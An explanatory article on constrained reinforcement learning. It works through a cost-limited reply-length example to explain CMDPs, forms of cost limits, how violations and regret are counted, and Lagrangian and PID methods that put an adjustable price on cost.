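# Reinforcement learning under cost and safety limits: keeping within them while the system is still learning

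## What it means to learn under a limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system starts in some situation, called the state, picks one of the available actions, and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the action turned out. The action also influences which state comes next. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy is usually random, meaning that it gives each action a probability. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end. For a program that answers customers' questions, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, the reward might be a quality score, and an episode is one conversation. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the total reward averaged over the randomness in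 both the customers' behavior and the policy.

A reinforcement learning system learns by trying actions and comparing the results, because nobody tells it the right action in each state. It has to keep trying some actions that look poor, since a few bad outcomes may have been bad luck. In online learning, it does this while in service, so the same choices that produce its data can also cause expense or harm.

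A chess program can lose a million practice games without harming anyone. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) list cases where mistakes during learning could do harm, including robots working near people and question-answering systems that might mislead someone about a medical emergency. Most successes of reinforcement learning up to then had come from simulators, but they expected this to change for systems that deal with people, because people are hard to simulate well. The release note for OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the simulated test environments released with the paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without first having them.

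### Keeping cost apart from reward

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, whose textbook treatment is Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on the earlier history. "Constrained" means that each step produces, besides the reward *r*, at least one cost *c*: a measured quantity to keep low, such as money, tokens or harm. The designer sets a limit *d* on it. For an episode of *H* steps and a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that will

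maximise E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ]

subject to E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H ] ≤ d,

where E is the average over episodes when the system follows π. For processes without an end, the sums become discounted sums or long-run averages. The limit here applies to an average, so a single episode may cost more than *d* if others cost less; stricter forms exist. The formula has lasted: Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, still take it as the starting point.

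Ray and colleagues give two reasons against replacing the limit with a fixed penalty, in which the learner simply maximises the reward minus some multiple of the cost. First, a designer who knows what level of safety is acceptable cannot work out which multiple will produce it before running the learner. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing at all. Second, a multiple that gives the right behaviour at the end of training does not limit what happens during training. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, and reducing the cost below it makes nobody meaningfully safer. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding reductions below it.

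One objection to a separate cost is that it only moves the problem of specification, since somebody still has to write the cost down and can get it wrong, just as with a reward. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements in the same way as reward functions. They also conjecture that a cost transfers better between tasks, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. That is a fair argument for keeping cost and reward apart, but a CMDP limits only what its cost function records, so it places no limit on a harm that the function leaves out.

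### The running example

In a simple example, an assistant can give a short or a long reply to any question. A short reply has average quality 0.60 and costs 1 cent, while a long reply has average quality 0.80 and costs 4 cents. The average cost per reply may not exceed 2 cents. All questions are alike, so there is one state and one decision per episode, and a policy is a single number *p*, the probability of a long reply.

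The average cost is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 4 = 1 + 3*p* cents, so *p* can be at most 1/3 to stay within 2 cents. The average quality is 0.60 + 0.20*p*, which rises with *p*, so the best choice is *p* = 1/3. This means choosing short two times in three and long one time in three, for an average quality of 0.667.

| Policy | Average quality | Average cost (cents) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
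| Always short | 0.600 | 1.0 | Yes, with 1 cent unspent |
| Short 2/3, long 1/3 | 0.667 | 2.0 | Yes, exactly |
| Half and half | 0.700 | 2.5 | No |
| Always long | 0.800 | 4.0 | No |

Without the limit there would be no reason to randomise, since the long form is better, and an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that takes one definite action in each state. Under the limit, the definite policies are "always short", which forgoes half the available money, and "always long", which costs double what is allowed. The best policy lies between them, and a memoryless rule can reach it only by choosing between the two forms at random.

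The same numbers expose a deeper fault in the single combined score. Score each reply as quality minus *w* times its cost in cents. The short form scores 0.60 − w and the long form 0.80 − 4w, and the two are equal at *w* = 0.0667. With any smaller weight the system always sends long replies and breaks the limit. With any larger weight it always sends short ones. At exactly 0.0667 both forms score 0.533, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that cost 3 or 4 cents. No fixed weight picks out the one-third mixture as the single best answer. Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, makes this point in general: even someone who knew the ideal weight in advance could not recover the constrained optimum just by maximising the combined score, because policies that break the limit tie with it. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward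 is enough for convex MDPs*, reach a matching conclusion for a wider class of goals that includes constrained ones. No reward function that stays the same over time expresses them. (Methods that use a price on cost get round this by adjusting the price as they go.)

Some operators will dislike a policy that chooses at random. Szepesvári grants that randomness is hard to defend when a customer asks why they got one treatment and not another; controlled pseudorandom numbers make the choice reproducible but no easier to justify. For long-run averages, Ross (1989) proves in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that with a single constraint a non-random rotation is also optimal. In the example, the rotation is two short replies followed by a long one, which costs 6 cents for every three replies. The system then needs to remember its place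 in the cycle, and a customer who knows the cycle can time their question to get the long reply.

In the example, requiring a policy to use neither random choices nor memory lowers quality from 0.667 to 0.600. It also makes planning harder. Even checking whether any such policy meets a given set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. Szepesvári shows this in a proof that draws on work by Eugene Feinberg.

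### Solving the problem when the numbers are known

With one state, we could find the answer in two lines of algebra. With many states, the usual method for Markov decision processes is to work backwards from the end and pick the best action in each state separately. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that this can fail once there is a limit. If the limit is on money, for example, spending more in one state leaves less for the others, so the actions can't be chosen separately.

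The method in Altman's book changes the unknowns. Instead of asking what to do in each state, it asks how often each combination of state and action should occur. Write x(s, a) for the visit frequency of state *s* with action *a*: the probability, at a given step, that the system is in *s* and takes *a*. (The literature calls the full set of these numbers an occupancy measure.) Expected total reward is then the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states, actions and steps, and expected total cost is the same sum with *c* in place of *r*. Both are linear in the unknowns, with nothing squared or multiplied together, so the whole problem becomes a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Efroni and colleagues write it out in full. In terms of reward, it is to choose the visit frequencies that maximise expected total reward, subject to these conditions:

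- expected total cost is at most the limit;
- at the first step, the frequencies in each state add up to the probability of starting there;
- at every later step, the frequencies in each state add up to the probability of arriving there from the step before;
- no frequency is negative.

In state *s*, the policy takes action *a* with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of the frequencies of all actions in *s*. In the running example, the programme maximises 0.60 x(short) + 0.80 x(long) subject to x(short) + x(long) = 1 and x(short) + 4 x(long) ≤ 2. The solution is x(short) = 2/3 and x(long) = 1/3, as before.

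The arrival condition accounts for how an action affects what happens later. Suppose half of the customers who get a short first reply come back with a follow-up question, those who get a long one never do, and the 2-cent limit now applies to the average cost of a whole conversation. The condition then requires the frequency of follow-ups to equal half the frequency of short first replies. If the assistant still gives long first replies to one in three customers, a third of conversations reach a follow-up, and the average cost is 2.33 cents even if every follow-up gets a short reply. To get back to 2 cents, the assistant has to cut long first replies to one in five, because each short first reply adds an average of half a cent in follow-up costs.

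Linear programming also explains how much randomness to expect. A linear programme always has a best solution at a corner of the region of permitted values. Without a limit, the corners correspond to policies that never randomise. A limit cuts through the region and creates new corners partway along its edges, where two of these policies mix. One limit is enough to make randomising necessary in some problems, although Kushwaha and colleagues mention random policies only in connection with several limits. The mixing is also modest. Ross shows that with K limits on long-run averages, the system never needs to randomise in more than K states. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove a similar bound for discounted totals: at most one extra action per limit, compared with a policy that never randomises.

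The best constrained policy depends on where episodes start, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process. Szepesvári gives an example with two starting states. Episodes that start on the right gain one unit of the limited quantity. In episodes that start on the left, the system can either stand still or use up one unit to earn reward. On average, it may not use more than it gains. If half of episodes start on the left, it can earn the reward in all of them. If three quarters do, it can earn the reward in only a third of them, and if all do, it never can. The left-hand state itself is the same in all three cases. For an assistant, this means that a shift in the mix of incoming questions can make yesterday's best policy too expensive or more restrictive than necessary, even if every price and quality score stays the same.

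### When the learner does not know the costs

Everything so far assumed that someone could write 0.60, 0.80, 1 and 4 into the programme. A learner starts without those numbers. It has to send long replies to find out their cost, and if that cost is too high, it has already incurred it. One trial is rarely enough, because replies vary. The confidence intervals that Efroni and colleagues build around each estimated cost shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so halving their width takes about four times as many trials.

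"The system keeps within the limit" can therefore mean that the policy at the end of training does so, or that every policy used along the way does too. The first is enough for training in a simulator. When a system learns in service, people usually care about the second, and Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as requiring the constraints to hold during training as well as deployment. A method can achieve the first without the second. Efroni and colleagues say that the widely used methods based on an adjustable penalty for breaking the limit may eventually converge to the right policy but guarantee nothing about the policies in between.

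Suppose the assistant first sends short and long replies half and half for 100 questions, learns the four numbers perfectly, and then switches to the best mixture for good. Its final policy is flawless, but the first 100 replies cost about 250 cents where the limit allowed 200, and the average after 1,000 replies is still 2.05 cents. The assistant could bring the average back to 2 cents by sending 50 short replies in a row before it switches to the best mixture. That may be good enough if the limit is on money. If the limit is on harm to customers, 50 harmless replies later do nothing for the customers who were already hurt.

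At the other extreme, an assistant can send only short replies if its operator knows that these keep it within the limit. It then stays within the limit throughout, but it never learns how much better a long reply would be, and it loses 0.067 of quality on every question, or about 67 points over 1,000 questions. A central question in the whole subject is how much of that loss a system has to accept for a given level of certainty that it will stay within the limit while it is still learning.

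Ray and colleagues compared methods on 18 simulated robot tasks, using a learner that ignored cost as the baseline. They recorded the reward and excess cost of each final policy, as well as the average cost per step over training. When they added an adjustable penalty on cost to the same learner, its final policy had 2.6% of the baseline's excess cost but earned only 24% of its reward. Its average cost over training was 24.5% of the baseline's. The two cost percentages are not directly comparable, since the training figure includes cost that the limit permits, and a long period of low cost late in a run can bring down the average despite high costs early on. Still, a reader who saw only the final policy's excess cost would know very little about what happened during training.

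## Choosing the form of the limit and how to count breaches

Two very different policies can meet the same limit on average cost. Suppose policy X spends exactly 2 cents on every question. Policy Y usually spends 1 cent, but one time in a hundred it spends 101 cents on a long search. Y's average is also 2 cents (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101). If the replies are equally good, a 2-cent limit on the average gives an operator no reason to prefer X, even if a single 101-cent reply would be a serious problem. To rule out Y, the operator needs a different form of limit.

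### The forms a limit can take

Let C be the total cost of one episode and *d* the amount the designer sets, which can differ between forms of the limit.

The limit used so far, E[C] ≤ d, suits quantities that add up over many episodes, such as money and tokens. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to expected cost having the same structure as expected reward, which lets a learner handle both with the same tools. The limit does not prevent rare episodes with very high cost, as Y shows.

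A chance constraint limits how often an episode may cost too much:

P(C > d) ≤ ε

A chance constraint suits events that either happen or don't. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a spacecraft crashing on landing, a legged robot falling over and an investor going bankrupt. With d = 10 cents and ε = 0.5%, X passes and Y fails, because 1% of Y's replies cost more than 10 cents. With ε = 2%, Y passes. It would still pass if those replies cost 101 dollars each, because a chance constraint counts breaches but ignores their size.

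Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes size into account. It is the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes. At ε = 5%, the worst five of Y's replies in every hundred are one at 101 cents and four at 1 cent, so the CVaR is 21 cents. For X it is 2 cents. The general formula is

CVaR = the minimum over η of { η + E[ max(0, C − η) ] / ε } ≤ d

where η is a trial cut-off between the worst episodes and the rest. For Y the best cut-off is 1 cent, which gives 1 + (0.01 × 100) / 0.05 = 21. Kushwaha and colleagues mention investment portfolios and the side effects of medical treatment as uses. CVaR is still an average, though, and with d = 25 cents Y would pass.

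Sometimes one breach is too many. Exceeding the permitted torque on a robot's joint, the dose of a drug or the voltage in a power grid can do damage at once, and the natural limit is then

c ≤ d at every step, with probability one.

Y fails this for any *d* below 101 cents. A per-step limit does not stop small permitted costs from adding up over a long episode, and it can also forbid harmless peaks. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which can tolerate a burst of high energy use but not an empty battery. For the drone, the designer can instead require the total cost to stay within *d* with probability one: P(C ≤ d) = 1.

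A hard budget applies to actual spending over all episodes together. If B is the budget and c₁, …, cₙ are the costs of the replies so far, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

and the service stops or shrinks when the money is gone. Efroni and colleagues contrast this with a CMDP, where the length of the learning process does not depend on what the learner has spent. Give each policy 200 cents for 100 questions. X uses exactly 200. Y needs 100 cents if no long search occurs, 200 if there is one and 300 if there are two. Two or more occur in about 26% of runs, and Y then runs out before the last question. A hard budget caps the bill, but it does not stop a system from spending everything early and leaving later customers with nothing.

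The limit can also refer to a baseline policy, one that the operator already trusts. With r̄₀ for the baseline's expected reward per episode and r̄ₖ for that of the policy in episode *k*, the requirement is

r̄₁ + … + r̄ₖ ≥ (1 − α) × k × r̄₀, for every k

where α is the permitted loss. This suits a company that is replacing a working system and does not want service to get worse in the meantime. Learners of this kind build up credit by running the baseline and then spend it on experiments. Efroni and colleagues grant that these methods have strong guarantees, but judge them too cautious to perform well in practice. The requirement also carries over any fault of the baseline, and it does not limit cost. In the running example, "always long" easily beats a baseline of "always short" on quality while costing twice what the operator allows.

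| Limit | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average at most 2 cents | Kept | Kept |
| At most 0.5% of replies above 10 cents | Kept (0%) | Broken (1%) |
| Worst 5% of replies average at most 10 cents | Kept (2 cents) | Broken (21 cents) |
| No reply above 10 cents | Kept | Broken |
| 200 cents for 100 replies | Always lasts | Runs out early in 26% of runs |

Wachi and colleagues note that limits that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward than limits on averages. They let the choice depend on the application, which seems right.

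### Converting one form into another

A designer may want one form of limit but have software for another. Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms and show which can be rewritten as another without changing the set of permitted policies. They do this mainly by tracking the remaining budget. Suppose a conversation of three replies may cost 6 cents in total. After a 4-cent reply, the next may cost at most 2 cents. As long as costs are never negative, limiting the total is equivalent to limiting each step to the remaining budget. This turns a probability-one limit on the total into a probability-one limit on each step, and it works the same way for expected costs.

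The threshold in this conversion depends on past spending, so the system has to treat the remaining budget as part of its state, and the designer can't set the thresholds in advance. A fixed threshold of 2 cents per reply would also keep the conversation within 6 cents, but it would forbid one 4-cent reply followed by two 1-cent replies, which the original limit allows. Using the whole remaining budget as the threshold is too loose, because one reply can use it all. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore derives the threshold from the remaining budget, the number of steps left and the context.

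Chance constraints are harder to convert. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below ε also keeps the probability below ε. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost function. In an episode of *n* steps, an unsafe step has a cost of 1 − ε/n, a safe step has a cost of −ε/n, and the expected total may not exceed zero. However, a policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still break the converted limit. Suppose ε is 1% and a policy becomes unsafe in one episode out of 200, then stays unsafe for five steps. Its probability of an unsafe episode is 0.5%, which is below ε, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.025, which is above ε.

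An exact conversion charges a cost of 1 once in each episode that breaches the threshold, so the expected cost is the probability of a breach. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, explain why this works badly for strict limits. If a breach has probability *p*, only about *pN* of *N* episodes contain one, and the variance of the estimated probability, relative to *p*², grows as 1/(*pN*). CVaR has a similar weakness, because its estimate depends on the worst share ε of the episodes. Keeping the CVaR below *d* guarantees the chance constraint with the same *d* and ε, but again, meeting the chance constraint does not guarantee a CVaR below *d*. For example, at ε = 2% and *d* = 10 cents, Y meets the chance constraint but has a CVaR of 51 cents.

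Their own substitute uses the mean μ and variance σ² of all episodes, through a classical bound called Cantelli's inequality:

(1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d

Any policy that satisfies this condition also satisfies the chance constraint, but the condition is very conservative. Y has a variance of 99, so at ε = 2% it would pass only if *d* were about 72 cents or more. On three simulated tasks with a permitted breach rate of 2%, the method's average rates were 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, against 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% for a learner that counted breaches directly. On the first task, a walking robot with a limited battery, the method earned a reward of 81, against 203 for the counting learner and 1,321 for a learner without a limit. The breach rates cover only the second half of training, so they leave out the early breaches that matter most to a system learning in service. Tangri and Calliess also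 warn against assuming that costs follow a normal distribution. On the walking task, that assumption would have understated the breach rate by a factor of about two million.

The surveys disagree about whether per-step limits are harder than limits on a total. Kushwaha and colleagues call them significantly harder because they must hold for every random outcome. Wachi and colleagues find them easier, in theory and in practice. They list 18 online methods for limits on an expected total and credit only one with a guarantee during training. For a fixed per-step limit that must hold with probability one, they credit seven of eight. The difference in these counts may partly reflect which problems people choose, since a per-step limit is easy to check when the cost of an action is known beforehand and hard to check when the damage appears ten steps later. Expected-cost limits can also be met during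 learning. Kitamura and colleagues cite three methods that satisfy one in every episode, for problems small enough to list every state.

### Counting breaches during learning

Once the form is settled, there has to be a way of adding up how badly a learner does along the way. Let r̄ₖ and c̄ₖ be the expected reward and expected cost of the policy in episode *k*, and r* the expected reward of the best policy within the limit. Efroni and colleagues define three totals over K episodes, written here for a reward to maximise:

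regret = (r* − r̄₁) + … + (r* − r̄_K)

signed violation = (c̄₁ − d) + … + (c̄_K − d)

positive violation = max(0, c̄₁ − d) + … + max(0, c̄_K − d)

In the running example the limit is 2 cents and the best permitted quality is 0.667. Suppose a learner tries three policies in three episodes:

| Episode | Share of long replies | Expected cost | Cost minus limit | Expected quality | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
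| 1 | 0 | 1 cent | −1 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 cents | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3 cents | +1 | 0.733 | −0.067 |
| Total | | | 0 | | 0 |

The signed violation is zero, although the policy in episode 3 exceeded the limit by half. The positive violation is 1 cent. Regret is also zero, because the extra quality gained by breaking the limit made up for the quality lost to caution in episode 1. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that a learner can continue like this forever, unsafe in every second episode while both its signed violation and its regret stay at zero. Low regret therefore means little unless the positive violation is also low.

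Positive violation also limits the number of serious breaches. If it totals 50 cents over a run, at most 50 episodes can have used a policy that was 1 cent or more over the limit.

Regret uses each policy's expected reward, and the two violation totals use its expected cost, not the episode's actual cost. Policy Y therefore has a positive violation of zero against an average limit of 2 cents, even in the episode that costs 101 cents. Readers who see "zero violation" in a paper should check which form of limit it refers to. Costs can also cancel between the steps of one episode, so *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) adds up max(0, c − d) over every step the learner actually takes. If a conversation has replies costing 1, 1 and 4 cents and a limit of 2 cents per reply, the total is exactly the 6 cents allowed, but the step-wise violation is 2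 cents.

Whether cancelling is acceptable depends on the same distinction as in the earlier example, where the 50 short replies could make up for an overspend but not for harm. If a supplier sends one bill at the end of the month, a cheap Tuesday makes up for an expensive Monday, so positive violation would penalise harmless variation. Müller and colleagues point out that after a vehicle has crashed into a wall, careful driving in the next episode doesn't help. The drone's battery is an intermediate case. Low energy use in one part of a flight offsets high use in another, but saving energy on one flight doesn't help if the battery went flat on the previous one.

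Order also matters, because a company that pays in advance can run out of money halfway through the month even if its spending would have averaged out by the end. It should track the running total throughout, and the guarantees that Efroni and colleagues prove for signed violation hold at every point of the run.

### Unit, period and population

A limit of "at most 2" needs a unit, such as cents, tokens or harmful replies. The unit determines what the system can trade off. If every harmful reply counts as 1, an insult counts as much as dangerous medical advice.

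The period a limit covers determines which costs can offset each other, so a monthly limit permits a very bad day that a daily limit would not. Discounting, which many standard formulas include, also shortens the period, but less visibly. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cent spent at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a cent, although the supplier will charge the full cent. For chance constraints, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that discounting can let the probability of a breach slightly exceed the permitted level unless the designer tightens the limit.

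The population is the set of cases that the average covers. A rate of one harmful reply in 1,000 can mean one in 100 for a tenth of the users and none for everybody else. An operator who objects to that needs a separate limit for each group.

With several limits, Efroni and colleagues compute the violation of each one separately and report the largest. Using fewer tokens than allowed therefore can't offset harm above its limit, but the largest violation doesn't show how many limits the system broke. If five chance constraints each allow a breach in 1% of episodes, up to 5% of episodes can break at least one.

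### Limits that no policy can meet

In the running example, the cheapest policy costs 1 cent per reply, so no policy meets an average limit of 0.9 cents. A limit of exactly 1 cent permits only "always short", which leaves nothing to learn. When the numbers are known, the designer can find the strictest limit that a policy can meet by ignoring reward and minimising cost.

For their methods based on linear programming, Efroni and colleagues assume only that some policy meets the limits. For their methods that adjust a penalty on cost, they assume that some policy meets the limits with room to spare, called slack. Müller and colleagues and Kitamura and colleagues also assume slack. A learner that has to keep within the limit throughout needs slack because its estimates are uncertain. Suppose the limit is 2 cents and the data so far show only that a short reply costs between 0 and 2.5 cents and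 that a long one may cost more. If the learner accepts only policies that are safe in the worst case, none qualifies, even though "always short" actually costs 1 cent. Kitamura and colleagues describe this problem in the early stages of learning, and their method runs a known safe policy until the uncertainty has shrunk.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes between poor policy training and bad limit design as causes of an unmet limit. In its emergency-braking example, a policy trained for 50 steps entered the forbidden region, but training it for 10,000 steps basically solved the problem. In another example, a controller that checked the limit only a few steps ahead reached states from which it could no longer comply. Checking far enough ahead eliminated this failure.

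Limits that are manageable one at a time can stop an agent from learning its task when they are combined. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated agent that could reach its goal under any one of its limits. Under all of them at once, it kept every limit but never completed the task, because it had settled into trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without a breach. When the researchers added a required success rate as a further constraint, the agent met every constraint and reached the goal, which showed that the limits were compatible.

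Many learners weight cost by a multiplier that rises while cost is above the limit, and this multiplier is the usual warning sign. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives each state its own multiplier. Under its interpretation, zero means that the limit isn't restricting the policy in that state, a positive finite value means that it is, and a value that grows without bound means that no policy can meet the limit there. In practice, somebody has to choose a cut-off for treating a multiplier as unbounded.

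A rising Lagrange multiplier can also mean that the learner hasn't found a good policy yet. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the multiplier for a limit that stayed unmet for a long time kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers prevented the collapse, but it also stopped them from growing without end, which removes the warning sign. An operator who is unsure can train a policy on cost alone. If that policy gets below the limit, the limit is achievable and the problem is with the learner. If it doesn't, the limit may be too strict, or the policy may have been poorly trained.

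## Putting an adjustable price on cost

In the running example, no fixed weight on cost singles out the best mixture of replies, because at the balancing weight of 0.0667 quality points for each cent spent, every mixture scores the same. A learner can still reach the right mixture if the weight rises when the assistant spends too much and falls when it spends too little. Researchers call this adjustable weight a Lagrange multiplier. It sets how much reward the learner loses for each unit of cost.

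### From a limit to a price

Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost, and λ for the price. The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

A policy's score falls by λ for each unit of cost above the limit d and rises by λ for each unit below it. Since λ × d is the same for every policy, the best policy at a fixed price λ is the best policy of an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward at each step is r − λc. Kushwaha and colleagues set this out for any number of limits, each with its own price. The method is popular largely because any standard learning algorithm can handle this reward without modification.

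Now let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at price λ. It can't be lower than r*, the reward of the best permitted policy, because that policy costs at most *d* and so scores at least r* at any price. Every price therefore gives an upper bound on r*, and the dual problem is to find the price with the lowest bound. In the running example,

g(λ) = max(0.60 − λ, 0.80 − 4λ) + 2λ = max(0.60 + λ, 0.80 − 2λ)

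At a price of zero the bound is 0.80, and at 0.10 it is 0.70. It is lowest at λ = 0.0667, where the two terms are equal and the bound is 0.667, which equals the best permitted quality. This match between the lowest bound and the best permitted reward is called strong duality. It holds for CMDPs as long as the policy may randomise, because they are then linear programmes in the visit frequencies. If the assistant had to use one form of reply for everybody, the best permitted quality would drop to 0.600 while the lowest bound stayed at 0.667.

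The right price also shows how much reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.3 cents would add 0.3 × 0.0667 = 0.02 to the average quality. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rate varies a lot for simulated robots. On one task, reward climbed steeply as the allowed cost rose to about 20 and barely moved after that, so a limit of 10 reduced reward sharply, while a limit of 40 hardly affected it.

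### Why slack keeps the price finite

Suppose some policy π₀ costs at most d − ξ, where the slack ξ is greater than zero. This assumption is known as Slater's condition. At any price, π₀ alone guarantees that g(λ) is at least R(π₀) + λξ. At the best price λ*, g equals r*, so

λ* ≤ (r* − R(π₀)) / ξ

"Always short" has a slack of 1 cent, which gives λ* ≤ 0.0667. An operator who doesn't know r* can replace it with the highest possible quality, 1, and get a looser bound of 0.4. If the limit were 1.1 cents, the slack would be 0.1 cents and the looser bound would be 4.

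Even short replies exceed the impossible limit of 0.9 cents by 0.1 cents, so the price rises after every round.

### The loop, step by step

A primal-dual method alternates between the policy (the primal variable) and the price (the dual variable):

1. Run the current policy for one or more episodes.
2. Estimate its average reward and average cost.
3. Improve the policy on reward minus price times cost.
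4. Change the price to max(0, λ + η × (C − d)), where C is the estimated cost and η is the step size.
5. Go back to the first step.

The price update is a step of gradient descent on g, since the slope of g is *d* minus the cost of the best policy at the current price. A negative price would reward the system for incurring cost, so the update takes the maximum with zero.

Suppose the learner already knows the four numbers of the running example and always picks the better form at the current price. The price starts at 0 and the step is 0.02.

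| Round | Price before | Reply | Cost minus limit | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | Long | +2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | Long | +2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | Short | −1 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.06 | Long | +2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | Short | −1 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.08 | Short | −1 | 0.06 |

From then on the learner repeats the sequence long, short, short. This is the same rotation that replaces random choice when the limit applies to a long-run average. The price keeps moving around 0.0667 without settling there.

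After 12 rounds the assistant has sent five long replies and seven short ones. The signed violation is 5 × 2 − 7 × 1 = 3 cents, and the positive violation is 5 × 2 = 10 cents.

The signed figure can be read off the price. Each round adds η × (cost − limit) to the price, so as long as the price has started at zero and has never had to be clipped there,

signed violation = price / step

which is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3 cents. If clipping does occur, the price ends up higher than this running total, and the signed violation is at most price / step. A price that stays bounded therefore keeps the signed violation bounded too, however long the run. After 1,200 rounds it is still 3 cents. The positive violation has by then grown to 802 cents, because every third customer gets a reply from a policy that costs twice the limit.

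The step size η also affects reward. With cost charged at the current price, the learner's policy scores at least as well as the best permitted policy, so any reward it loses relative to that policy must be offset by lower cost, valued at the same price. Summed over K rounds, with a starting price of zero, this gives a regret of at most η × K × M² / 2, where M is the largest distance between cost and limit. A smaller step lowers this bound but lets more excess cost build up before the price responds. With a step proportional to 1/√K, the bounds on regret and total excess cost both grow like √K.

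Efroni and colleagues prove bounds that grow like √K for two price-based methods that also have to estimate the rewards, costs and transitions. They could bound only the signed violation for these methods, but their linear programming methods have a √K bound on positive violation. They left open whether a price-based method could match that bound.

### Overshoot and oscillation

If the price starts at zero, spending initially carries no penalty. With a step of 0.02, the assistant sends two long replies before the price passes 0.0667. With a step of 0.002, it sends 17 and overspends by 34 cents before its first short reply. If the price starts at 0.20 with a step of 0.02, the assistant sends seven short replies and then follows the usual rotation. Total spending then never exceeds the allowance, and the initial caution lowers total quality by about 0.47 points. That loss is small if the limit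 matters from the first day, but the operator has to know roughly what counts as a high price to choose the starting value.

This depends on the units. If the same assistant's quality is scored out of 100, the right price becomes 6.67 points for each cent. With a step of 0.02 and a starting price of zero, the assistant now gives 167 long replies before its first short one.

A delay in responding to the price makes the swings larger. So far the learner has responded immediately, but a neural network changes its behaviour over many updates. Suppose the assistant always acts on the price from three rounds earlier. It then settles into a cycle of five long replies followed by ten short ones. The cost still averages 2 cents over each cycle, but the running overspend now peaks at 10 cents instead of 5.

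The usual remedy comes from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They build on an analysis from 1988 by Platt and Barr, who showed that learning with an adjustable multiplier behaves like an oscillating spring. The running example shows why. Let the share *p* of long replies change gradually, at a rate of 0.20 − 3λ, which is the advantage of long replies at the current price. Let the price change at a rate of α × (3p − 1), the excess cost times a step size α. Combining the two, and ignoring the points where *p* or the price is clipped, gives

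acceleration of p = −9α × (p − 1/3)

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so *p* swings around one third forever. The price lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, so it is highest when the cost is already falling through the limit, and it keeps pushing the cost down. The swings don't shrink because reward and cost change linearly with the policy in this example. In many problems the relationship is nonlinear, which provides some damping.

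A larger α makes the swings shorter, and also smaller if the learner starts at the right mixture with a price of zero. In Stooke and colleagues' simulations of a four-legged robot, raising the step size likewise shrank the cost swings until they disappeared, but very large steps reduced the reward. Cost estimates are noisy, and a price that follows every fluctuation jumps between its extremes and leaves the robot little chance to learn its task.

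### Adding friction with PID control

In the language of control engineering, the ordinary update is integral control, because the price is a sum of past excesses. Stooke and colleagues add the two other standard terms. After each batch of episodes, with C the latest average cost, they compute

Δ = C − d

I = max(0, previous I + Δ)

D = max(0, C − previous C)

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × D)

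The integral term I is the running total from before. The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. It acts as friction in the spring equation. The derivative term responds when cost is rising, even below the limit. Suppose the average cost rises from 1.0 to 1.4 to 1.8 cents under the 2-cent limit. An ordinary price that started at zero would still be zero. With K_P = K_I = 0.02 and K_D = 0.2, the new price is 0.02 × (−0.2) + 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.076. This is above 0.0667, so short replies now score better and the learner starts to economise before it has overspent. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the ordinary method.

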